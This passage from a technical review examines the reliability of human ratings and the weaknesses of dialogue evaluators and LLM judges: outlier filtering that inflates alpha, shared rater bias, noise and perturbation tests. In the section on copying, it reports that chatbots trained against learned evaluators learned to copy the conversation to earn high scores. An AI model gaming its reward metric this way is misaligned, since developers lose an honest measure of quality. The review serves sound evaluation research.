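For all 3,600 ratings in the 2020 study, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.431, far below the 0.67 needed for even tentative conclusions. After Zhao and colleagues removed 895 ratings as outliers, alpha for the remaining 2,705 was 0.815, just above the usual threshold for good reliability.

Zhao and colleagues found the outliers by using the median instead of the mean and standard deviation, which extreme values distort. *Detecting outliers* (Leys, Ley and colleagues, 2013) recommends this method for that reason. It divides each rating's distance from the group's median by the median of those distances, usually scaled up by 1.48, and removes ratings for which the result exceeds a threshold. Leys and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2.5, according to easystats' *check outliers*, a guide to statistical software, but Zhao and colleagues used 1.0.

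This rule is very strict for groups of four whole-number ratings. If the ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3.5 and the distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The median distance is 1, or 1.48 after scaling, so both the 2 and the 5 count as outliers. With a threshold of 2.5, all four ratings would stay. Across all possible groups of four, the stricter rule nearly always keeps the two middle ratings, along with any equal to them, and discards the rest.

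Such a rule raises alpha no matter how bad the ratings are. If the workers had ignored the replies and picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, alpha would be 0 for the complete ratings but about 0.5 after this rule, because most of the ratings left in each group would be close together. The figure of 0.815 therefore overstates how much the workers agreed and isn't comparable to an alpha of 0.8 for a complete set of ratings.

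The human scores may still be good. The middle ratings are a sensible summary of four opinions, and the rule probably removed many careless answers. But it also removed sincere minority opinions, and we can't tell from the higher alpha how many discarded ratings were of each kind.

*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) calculates alpha on all its ratings to get a more realistic figure, and contrasts this with an earlier study that first dropped sentences without majority agreement. Filtering also affects HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets used to check LLM judges. Narayanan notes that they release only the three most similar ratings out of up to five, which makes their reliability look too high.

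Researchers can remove careless raters without selecting for agreement. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) asked each worker to chat with five ordinary chatbots and one that gave random, garbled replies, without saying which was which. They discarded workers who did not rate the garbled chatbot significantly lower, 76 of 249 in the first round. The filter never compared workers with each other, so it could not create agreement the way the 2020 rule did.

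### The error in an average of four ratings

The complete ratings give a better idea of how much random error there was. Alpha describes single ratings, and averages are more reliable. If R is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of n ratings is

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For four ratings with a reliability of 0.431, it gives

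4 × 0.431 / (1 + 3 × 0.431) = 0.75

About a quarter of the variance in the four-rating averages was therefore error. If their standard deviation was 1.42, like that of the final human scores, the error had a standard deviation of

1.42 × √0.25 = 0.71 points

This estimate is probably too high, because the 1.42 comes from scores after outlier removal. Nearly all the ratings would have had to be 1s or 5s for averages of all four ratings to vary that much with an alpha of 0.431. If the workers had used the five numbers equally often, the error would have been 0.53 points. A range of 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable, and even the lower end matches the stronger noise in the 2020 check.

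The stronger noise was therefore not extreme. Adding it to averages of four ratings reduces reliability about as much as using only two or three ratings per reply. Zhao and colleagues worried that noise of this size might distort the original human judgement, but the averages probably already contained at least this much error before they removed outliers.

The estimate assumes that alpha is the expected correlation between two single ratings, which is about right for ratings on a numerical scale. It also assumes that workers are interchangeable, with equally reliable ratings and independent errors. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to five LLM judges, mostly from different companies, and calls this second assumption only approximate. If workers make the same errors, those errors are counted in alpha as real differences between replies, and the true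 reliability is lower than 0.75.

Reliability also limits how highly an evaluator's scores can correlate with human ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models' ratings with people's, uses the square root of the reliability as the ceiling for a model that predicts the true value of every item exactly. For the 2020 ratings before filtering, the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87, so an evaluator with a correlation of 0.64 is closer to the best possible result than it would be if the ceiling were 1.

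### Limits of the scale and uneven error

Ratings can't go below 1 or above 5, so a rater's error can only lower the score of a reply that deserves a 5 and raise the score of one that deserves a 1. Rater errors therefore pull the scores of good and bad replies toward the middle of the scale. Gaussian noise has no such limits, and it moves a human score of 5 above the top of the scale half the time unless the researcher clips the result.

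The size of the error also varies from reply to reply. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at 1,600 news summaries that three experts had rated for coherence from 1 to 5. The experts agreed more closely when the median rating was 1 or 5 than when it was 2, 3 or 4. Similar patterns are common in star ratings. An irrelevant reply such as "My cat is a lawyer" probably gets a 1 from nearly everyone, but people may reasonably disagree about "Movies are long."

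Uneven error makes little difference to an evaluator's overall Pearson correlation. If the errors are unrelated to the evaluator's scores, the loss depends only on their average variance. It matters more when researchers compare different groups of replies. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a ceiling that allows for it:

ceiling = √((V − E) / V)

V is the variance of the average ratings. E is the variance among each item's ratings divided by that item's number of ratings, averaged over all items. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

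In Cumlin's example, a model that predicts the quality of speech recordings correlates at 0.87 with human ratings overall, but at only 0.39 for recordings with bursts of distortion. Dividing these correlations by their ceilings, 0.95 and 0.70, gives 0.92 and 0.56. Less reliable ratings therefore explain part of the drop, but the model is also worse at judging these recordings.

The way researchers ask for ratings changes the error too. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had groups of 40 workers rate chatbot replies in different ways. Agreement on coherence was 0.77 with a six-point scale and 0.92 when workers scored each reply relative to a human reply worth 100 points. But the correlation between coherence and readability, which are supposed to be separate qualities, also rose from 0.1 to 0.79. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect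 that the number 100 influenced both ratings. If so, some of the extra agreement came from a shared bias.

### A bias that raters and evaluator share

A bias that raters share with an evaluator can raise the evaluator's correlation with their scores even if it cannot recognise good replies. In an invented example with four replies, the evaluator scores only by length. The raters recognise quality, but they all score long replies half a point too high and short ones half a point too low.

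| Reply | Real quality | Human score | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and poor | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Short and good | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Long and poor | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Long and good | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

The evaluator's correlation with real quality is zero. With the human scores, it is

2 / √(5 × 4) = 0.45

This is higher than the 0.34 that ADEM reached in the 2020 study. The raters agree perfectly, so alpha is 1 and does not indicate a problem. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the correlation only to 0.41, so a researcher might conclude that the evaluator was robust.

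Something like this may happen with real dialogue evaluators. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared three of them with two simple measures of a reply, its length and its perplexity (how improbable its wording is according to a language model). Neither measure takes the conversation into account. On Topical-Chat, a combination of the two correlated significantly better with human scores than any of the learned evaluators did. On PersonaChat and DailyDialog, the best simple measure did about as well as the best learned evaluator.

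USL-H, the strongest of the three evaluators, had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores on PersonaChat and 0.51 with reply length. Longer replies in that collection may have been better, so this doesn't prove that the raters were biased. Even if longer replies were better there, the evaluator could lose much of its accuracy on a chatbot that writes long, bad replies.

The RoBERTa evaluator could have learned its raters' biases, because the same pool of 185 workers provided both its training and test ratings. If those workers favoured a certain kind of reply, the evaluator could have learned to favour it too and scored better on the test as a result. The original RUBER was trained without human ratings, so it could not have learned the workers' biases this way. Shared bias could therefore explain some of the gap between the RoBERTa evaluator's correlation of 0.64 and RUBER's 0.37, though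 nobody has measured how much.

### Noise as a test of correlation measures

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, also added noise to human scores, but to compare ways of measuring agreement. They started with expert ratings of English–German translations and made a copy, which took the place of an evaluator's scores. The undisturbed copy is a perfect evaluator by construction. They then disturbed the copy in different ways and calculated how far each measure of agreement fell:

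degradation = (result for perfect copy − result for disturbed copy) / (result for perfect copy − result for random scores)

A value of 0 means the disturbance had no effect, and 1 means the copy did no better than random scores.

They compared four measures. "Global Pearson" is one correlation across all translations, and "segment-wise Pearson" averages the separate correlations for each source sentence. The third is pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, which Deutsch had earlier helped develop. The fourth, their own proposal, takes the score differences between translations of the same sentence and calculates one Pearson correlation over those from all sentences.

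| Disturbance | Change to the copy | Least affected measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A separate Gaussian value added to every score | Global Pearson, Pearson on differences |
| Extreme outlier | One score replaced by an extreme value | Segment-wise Pearson, pairwise accuracy |
| System bias | The same amount added to all scores for one translation system | Global Pearson, Pearson on differences |
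| Segment bias | One random value per sentence, added to all its translations | All except global Pearson |

Noise injection works here because the researchers know how good the copy is and what they did to it, so any difference between the results must come from the measures. The 2020 check kept the measures the same and tested the evaluator instead. Adding noise can't test an evaluator, because it lowers every evaluator's result by the same percentage on average.

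Dilanni and Deutsch assume that a better measure degrades less, which is debatable for random noise because a noisier copy is a worse evaluator. They consider sensitivity to an outlier less serious than sensitivity to random noise because researchers can often find outliers by inspecting the data.

Segment bias is a useful model for dialogue, with conversations in place of source sentences. For example, raters might give lower scores to every reply in a dull conversation. The 2020 study calculated one correlation across replies to different conversations, so this bias could have affected the result. With all 900 replies, about nine per conversation, the researchers could have compared each reply only with other replies to the same message.

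### Results on items where people agree

Disagreement among raters can also make a poor evaluator look as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues examined about 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. For each pair, five people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier-generation LLM judge, label each pair 20 times, then compared its most common answer with the most common human answer.

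| Pairs | Share of pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha, people's majority and judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other. But on 11% of the pairs where all five people gave the same answer, the judge gave a different one. These are probably plain mistakes, which the overall figure doesn't show.

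The human alphas of 1.00 and 0.04 result largely from how the researchers sorted the pairs, so the gaps in each row are hard to interpret. The overall comparison isn't quite fair either, since a majority answer contains less random error than one person's. The judge's 11% error rate on the clearest cases avoids both problems.

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated two human labels per item and a third label chosen at random. With two possible labels, the random label matches any given person half the time. When the two people disagree, it matches exactly one of them. If people disagree on 60% of items, they match each other only 40% of the time, so the random labeller appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other. On items where people agree, the random label still matches them only half the time.

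Splitting the results by how much the raters agreed is just as useful for scores from 1 to 5. On the coherence ratings, the judge Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.49 with the median human rating overall, not far below the 0.55 among the experts. On the 12% of summaries where all three experts gave the same score, its alpha was only 0.35, although its Spearman correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Mistral never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, while the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. It ranked the summaries the experts agreed on fairly well but scored them too close to the middle.

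Researchers who try this on dialogue should expect a higher correlation on replies that people agree about, even if the evaluator is no better at judging them. Such replies tend to be very good or very bad, and a wider range of quality raises the correlation. It is safer to compare several evaluators on the same group of replies, or to measure the size of their errors.

### Two panels with different opinions

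Even reliable ratings may depend on who gave them. The judge in Narayanan's study agreed fairly well with the three experts but hardly at all with the five crowdworkers.

Correcting for random error does not remove the contradiction between the two panels. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, but its correlation with the crowdworkers stays at 0.03. Either result would look trustworthy to a researcher who had only one panel.

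Narayanan found that differences among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers seem to have responded partly to something that all summaries of an article had in common. This resembles segment bias, except that the entire panel shared it.

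It is not known why the crowdworkers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. Summary length does not explain the crowdworkers' ratings, since its correlations with them were at most 0.09. A tendency to give a summary similar scores on every criterion does not explain them either, because the crowdworkers' overall ratings also had almost no correlation with the experts'. The two groups received the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second. In the first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, so part of their agreement came from this procedure.

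The study covers one set of summaries and one family of judges, so it doesn't show how often panels differ this much. Narayanan looked at 13 collections used to check judges and found only this one suitable for comparing two panels item by item. Most of the others had no second panel or no longer recorded who gave which rating.

### Testing with real ratings

To measure how rating error affects an evaluator, a researcher can use the raters' disagreements instead of Gaussian noise. With four ratings per reply, one could average two chosen at random for each reply, correlate these averages with the evaluator's scores, and repeat this many times. The errors would then stay within the limits of the rating scale and still vary in size. Averages of two ratings in the 2020 data had a reliability of 0.60 by the Spearman–Brown formula. An evaluator that correlates at 0.64 with four-rating averages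 should therefore correlate at about 0.57 with two-rating averages.

All evaluators should lose the same 11% if their errors are unrelated to the raters'. An evaluator that clearly lost more or less than the others would need a closer look. For a human comparison, the average of the two ratings left out should correlate at about 0.60 with the average of the two picked. An evaluator at 0.57 would predict two workers' opinions nearly as well as two other workers do. As with MNLI, it could still make mistakes on the clearest cases.

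The groups of ratings must not overlap. Cumlin tested a common procedure that correlates the average from half the raters with the average from all of them. On one collection of speech ratings, it gave a reliability of 0.72, but the correlation between two separate halves was only 0.30. Cumlin also distinguishes between splitting each item's ratings and splitting the raters. Splitting the raters is stricter because all of a harsh rater's ratings end up in the same half. In the 2020 data, splitting the raters would put all four ratings for about one reply in eight in the same half, and the researcher would have to leave those replies out.

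Resampling can't reveal a bias that all the workers share. Detecting one requires a second panel, preferably recruited or instructed differently, because repeating the same procedure mainly tests for random error. When Ji and colleagues collected all their ratings again with the same set-up, the ten chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969 with those from the first round. This is strong evidence that the rankings were repeatable, but workers recruited in the same way could have had the same bias both times.

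Testing the RoBERTa evaluator against a second panel would have taken only 360 new ratings, four for each of the 90 test replies. If its lead over RUBER had been smaller with workers whose ratings it had not learned from, that would have been evidence that it had learned the first panel's preferences. Splitting the existing results by how much the raters agreed would have required no new ratings.

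## Tests that change the dialogue itself

Resampling the raters, adding noise and rounding all reuse the evaluator's existing scores. In a text perturbation test, researchers change the reply or the conversation, and the evaluator scores the new version. The result depends on how the evaluator processes text, so two evaluators that correlate equally well with human scores can get very different results.

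Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Correlation and Robustness*, ran something close to a noise check on text. They dropped 15% of the words in the earlier conversation at random, replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and measured the correlation with the original human scores again. For two existing evaluators, Spearman correlation fell by at most 0.016. This result is only partly reassuring, because an evaluator that ignored the conversation and scored only the reply would have shown no drop.

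A small change in score can also produce a large change in rank. When Yuan and colleagues changed the reply "yeah i did" to "yes i did", its score from an evaluator called USR rose from 0.995 to 0.999. This moved the reply from the 83rd percentile to the 99th, because so many of USR's scores are close to 1.

### Changes that should and should not lower the score

Rewording the reply "Sure, what's showing?" as "Sure, what's on?" should leave its score about the same, while reversing the words should lower it. Researchers need both kinds of change because a useless evaluator could pass either test alone. One that gives every reply a 3 would pass the first, and one that lowers its score after any change would pass the second.

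In *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, Khalid and Lee (2022) automatically altered replies in twelve ways and counted an error whenever an evaluator's score did not respond as it should. One evaluator, which predicts user satisfaction, made errors on only 4% of natural paraphrases, where the score should stay the same, but on 98% of unnatural paraphrases and 97% of contradictions, where it should fall. Its scores apparently hardly moved whatever the change. Another evaluator, based on GPT-2, correctly lowered its score for every unnatural paraphrase of a DailyDialog reply, but its scores also changed for 87% of the natural ones.

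### ADEM's scores for altered replies

Sai and colleagues altered the well-rated Twitter replies whose ADEM scores averaged 2.75. The last two columns compare ADEM's score for each altered reply with its score for the original.

| Reply | Average score | Correlation with original's score | Scored above original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | | |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 0.55 | 64% |
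| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 0.68 | 47% |
| Words reversed | 2.75 | 0.52 | 49% |
| Conversation repeated as the reply | 3.03 | not reported | not reported |
| "Fantastic! How are you?" | 3.18 | 0.34 | 87% |

Sai and colleagues thought an ideal evaluator would give the original replies a 5 and a repetition of the conversation a 1, but ADEM scored the repetition higher.

The constant average of 2.75 does not mean that ADEM ignores word order. Its scores for individual replies did change when the words were in reverse, but they rose about as often as they fell. Given the output spread of 0.34 for the original replies and 0.33 for the reversed ones, the changes had a standard deviation of

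√(0.34² + 0.33² − 2 × 0.52 × 0.34 × 0.33) = 0.33

The same calculation gives 0.31 for removing punctuation, which people hardly minded. They gave 150 replies without punctuation an average score of 4.83. ADEM's scores therefore moved about as much after a harmless change as after one that ruins most replies.

A researcher who measured only stability could easily have missed this. If a score counts as stable when it moves by less than half a point, and the changes are roughly normally distributed, about 87% of ADEM's scores would be stable both when the punctuation is missing and when the words are in reverse order. ADEM's scores are so close together that few of them can move by half a point.

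### How ADEM could still reach a correlation of 0.436

Lowe and colleagues measured ADEM's correlation with human scores on ordinary replies by people and chatbots, not on replies with their words reversed. An evaluator can do fairly well on ordinary replies by recognising suitable words, even if it cannot tell whether the words are in a sensible order.

The five invented replies to the movie suggestion illustrate this. Their human scores were 1 to 5, the evaluator's scores were 2.0, 3.1, 2.7, 3.0 and 4.2, and the Pearson correlation was 0.85. Now add a copy of each reply with its words reversed. People give all five copies a 1, but the evaluator ignores word order and gives each copy the same score as its original. Across all ten replies, the products still add up to 4.3, while the sums of squares rise to 20 for the human scores and 5.08 for the evaluator's:

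4.3 / √(20 × 5.08) = 0.43

The correlation has halved, although the evaluator has not changed. The original 0.85 was correct for the original replies, but it did not measure the correlation on reversed ones.

Sai and colleagues also looked for ordinary replies that ADEM overrates. For each conversation, they searched 470,000 Twitter replies for the one with the highest ADEM score. ADEM gave these top-scoring replies an average of 3.93, but people who rated 250 of them gave an average of only 1.9. A developer who used ADEM to pick the best of many candidates could get bad replies, because choosing the highest score also selects the replies that ADEM overrates most.

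### Evaluators that reward copying

Deriu and colleagues noticed that some of the chatbots they had trained against learned evaluators simply copied from the conversation. They then measured how each evaluator scored plain copies. These are the average scores on DailyDialog (each evaluator has its own scale):

| Evaluator | Human replies | Copied conversation |
|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | 0.928 | 0.998 |
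| USR, language-model part | 0.409 | 0.811 |
| USR, combined | 7.904 | 9.429 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 |
| Blender language model | 0.183 | 0.233 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Five of the six evaluators scored copies above human replies. Across DailyDialog and two other collections, copies scored higher than human replies in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the strategies that the chatbots had learned scored higher in 15. The sixth evaluator, ATT, never scored copies above human replies, but it gave one fixed, mostly meaningless reply an average score of 0.435, hundreds of times its average for human replies.

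Deriu and colleagues trained each chatbot ten times and kept the run with the highest score, so the learned strategies show how badly an evaluator can fail but not how often it will. The results for copying are more worrying because copying required no such search.

One likely cause is that many evaluators, like RUBER, learn to tell true replies from random ones. Random replies rarely share words with the conversation, so an evaluator can learn to treat shared words as a sign of a good reply.

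*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this with irrelevant replies that people wrote using words from the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker says that push-ups are "a piece of cake", and an irrelevant reply offers the speaker a piece of cake before the gym. The table shows how accurately three evaluators separated good replies from irrelevant ones. The researchers built the evaluator DEB on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, and trained it on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

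| Evaluator | Random irrelevant replies | Irrelevant replies with shared words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 75% | 60% |
| RUBER | 78% | 65% |
| DEB | 88% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. DEB's extra training helped a lot with random replies but hardly at all with the harder ones. Adding the harder replies to its training data raised its accuracy on them to 93% and left its accuracy on random replies at 89%. Developers can therefore fix a known weakness, at least for replies written in the same way.

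### Equal correlations and unequal failure rates

LLM judges can have these problems too. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models such as ChatGPT and PaLM 2 on replies with contradictions, repetition and other faults, and none handled all of them.

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, compared such failures with correlations. They used 100 DailyDialog conversations, with the rated replies that Zhao and colleagues had released, and 60 from Topical-Chat. For each conversation they made about 20 flawed replies of four kinds:

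- the original reply with a speaker tag such as "teacher:" in front,
- a stock reply such as "Hello",
- the original with its grammar damaged,
- a repetition of something from the conversation.

They then counted how often the original reply failed to score higher than the flawed one. The paper's method section defines this rate the opposite way, as the share of cases in which the original scores higher. But the results table's caption and the discussion both treat the lowest rate as best, so a high rate is bad.

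These are the results on DailyDialog. UniEval is a smaller model that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, and the others are LLM judges that gave whole-number or probability-weighted scores.

| Evaluator | Kendall correlation | Speaker tag | Stock reply | Damaged grammar | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.349 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.488 | 19% | 6% | 6% | 35% |
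| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.488 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, whole numbers | 0.562 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

Mixtral and GPT-3.5 have the same correlation, but Mixtral failed on 19% of the speaker tags and GPT-3.5 on 1%. A developer whose chatbot sometimes puts a speaker's name before its replies could not learn this from the correlations.

GPT-4o had the highest correlation when it gave whole numbers, yet it failed on more than a quarter of the speaker tags. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to ties, which their test counts as failures. Counting ties as failures is debatable, because "Sure, what's showing?" is arguably just as good an answer with "user:" in front of it, and a person might give both versions a 4. Some judges scored the content of the tagged reply higher, which is a clearer mistake.

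Results also depend on the dataset. UniEval failed on 76% of repetitions in DailyDialog but only 4% in Topical-Chat. Its developers had trained it on altered Topical-Chat conversations, which may explain part of the difference. Vasselli and colleagues also suggest that longer replies are easier to tell from repetitions, and the original replies averaged 23 tokens in Topical-Chat and 8 in DailyDialog.

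### The missing test of the RoBERTa evaluator

Nobody seems to have published a text perturbation test of the RoBERTa evaluator. Vasselli and colleagues used its developers' data but not the evaluator, and neither Deriu and colleagues nor Khalid and Lee included it. The only evidence is Zhao and colleagues' remark that they had found no reply that always fooled it.

Reversing the words and copying the conversation would be especially worth testing. Reversing the words would show whether bad grammar affects the evaluator's scores, which hardly correlated with people's ratings of grammar. The evaluator may also reward copying, because the first stage of its training, next-sentence prediction, resembles the training of evaluators that do. The second stage, on human ratings, may have reduced the problem, but its 720 replies came from people and text generators and probably included few plain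 copies.

Such a test would take little work. The researchers could automatically alter the original replies in a few hundred DailyDialog conversations that the evaluator had not seen, then compare the scores. They would not need new human ratings for changes that obviously ruin a reply.

### Whether LLM judges notice a change in quality

In 2026, several groups tested whether current judges respond to the quality they are supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured two rates for seven judges:

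- invariance: the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that should not matter,
- sensitivity: the share of verdicts that change after an edit that should matter.

The judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. For example, if a study shows that a method may work in one river basin, an edited claim might extend this to all basins or drop the word "may". The harmless edits changed only layout, word order or style. Three people independently checked which edits changed how much a sentence claimed.

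A judge can become more sensitive just by changing its verdict more readily. Chen and colleagues therefore asked the judges for grades and converted these into verdicts, using a cut-off for each judge that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher. Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges changed their verdicts more often after real changes than after harmless edits (5.5%), but they still missed about two-thirds of the real changes. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of them.

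The judges reacted to 45% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21% of those that removed a word like "may". These figures come from single scientific claims and may not carry over to chat. But a dialogue evaluator faces similar small differences in wording when a chatbot sounds more certain than it should.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on material closer to dialogue. It used MT-Bench, where the judge grades multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and a set of maths problems, where the judge decides whether an answer is correct. The harmless edits included changes to the judge's instructions, such as reordering the criteria.

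| Judge | MT-Bench: changed by harmless edits | MT-Bench: damage detected | Maths: changed by harmless edits | Maths: damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2% | 68.9% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 65.4% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.4% | 53.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

On MT-Bench, Gemma was the most stable judge, but it detected the least damage and agreed least with the correct grades. A developer who chose a judge by stability alone would have picked the worst of the three. On the maths problems, Gemma was both the least stable and the least sensitive, so stability does not always come at the expense of sensitivity.

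The MT-Bench figures depend on what counts as a change in score. In the paper's worked example, Hassell and colleagues allowed a harmless edit to move the score by one point, but counted any drop after a damaging edit as a detection. A judge that took off one point after every edit would have scored perfectly on both measures.

Another approach is to keep the conversation unchanged and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 conversations about health. If the original criterion rewarded a reply for recommending a doctor, the new one might reward it for not doing so. A judge that applied the criterion would reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of replies written by the language model Gemma and 32.2% of those by LLaMA. It may have relied on a general impression of the reply instead. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, which could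 have introduced errors, though the researchers checked them by hand.

Tools for testing judges now combine harmless and harmful changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes replies with the opposite meaning, which should reverse the verdict, and paraphrases and layout changes, which should not. One of the five changes in *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats some of a reply's sentences, making it longer and worse. A judge that scores the padded version higher is rewarding length.

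### Uncertain answers and unnatural replies

Researchers do not always agree on how a score should respond to a change in the dialogue, so the same behaviour can pass one test and fail another. Sai and colleagues thought removing punctuation should hardly matter, and their human ratings support this. Vasselli and colleagues counted it as a failure when a reply without punctuation scored as high as the original, which happened in 21% to 39% of cases for their LLM judges. Mehri and colleagues also list unchanged scores after dropping punctuation as a sign that an evaluator is easy to fool.

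Automatic changes can also go wrong. Khalid and Lee inspected 250 of their changes and found that 84% worked as intended. If the other 16% were meant to make a reply worse but didn't, a perfect evaluator would have an error rate of about 16%. Differences of a few percentage points between evaluators therefore mean little, although faulty changes can't explain error rates above 90%.

Chen and colleagues found it hard to produce even apparently harmless changes. Their language model often padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. After the researchers filtered these out, the three annotators still disagreed about whether extra detail changed what a sentence claimed. The researchers excluded both kinds of lengthening edit, so the invariance figure covers only changes of layout, word order and style. In a separate check, they found that all seven judges had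 a slight bias towards longer sentences, with correlations between 0.025 and 0.114.

The result also depends on the choice of edits. When Hassell and colleagues had a different language model write the edits, the share of damage that judges detected moved by 7.5 percentage points on average, while the share of verdicts changed by harmless edits moved by 0.5 points. An evaluator may also pass every test and still fail on a fault that the tests don't cover.

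Many of the changes produce replies that no current chatbot would write. A developer whose chatbot always writes grammatical sentences may not care how an evaluator scores reversed ones. An evaluator's mistakes on these replies matter more when its scores are used as a reward in training, because the chatbot may then learn to produce strange replies. Contradictions and irrelevant replies that share words with the conversation are more realistic tests for comparing finished chatbots.

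Human ratings of the altered replies help show whether an evaluator scored them correctly. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues collected ratings for 400 replies in which they had removed common words or replaced words with synonyms. BERT+DNN seemed robust because it accepted 91% of the replies with synonyms, compared with 94% of the originals, but its scores for the replies with synonyms had a correlation of −0.02 with the human ratings. DEB accepted fewer of these replies, 81%, but its correlation was 0.68.
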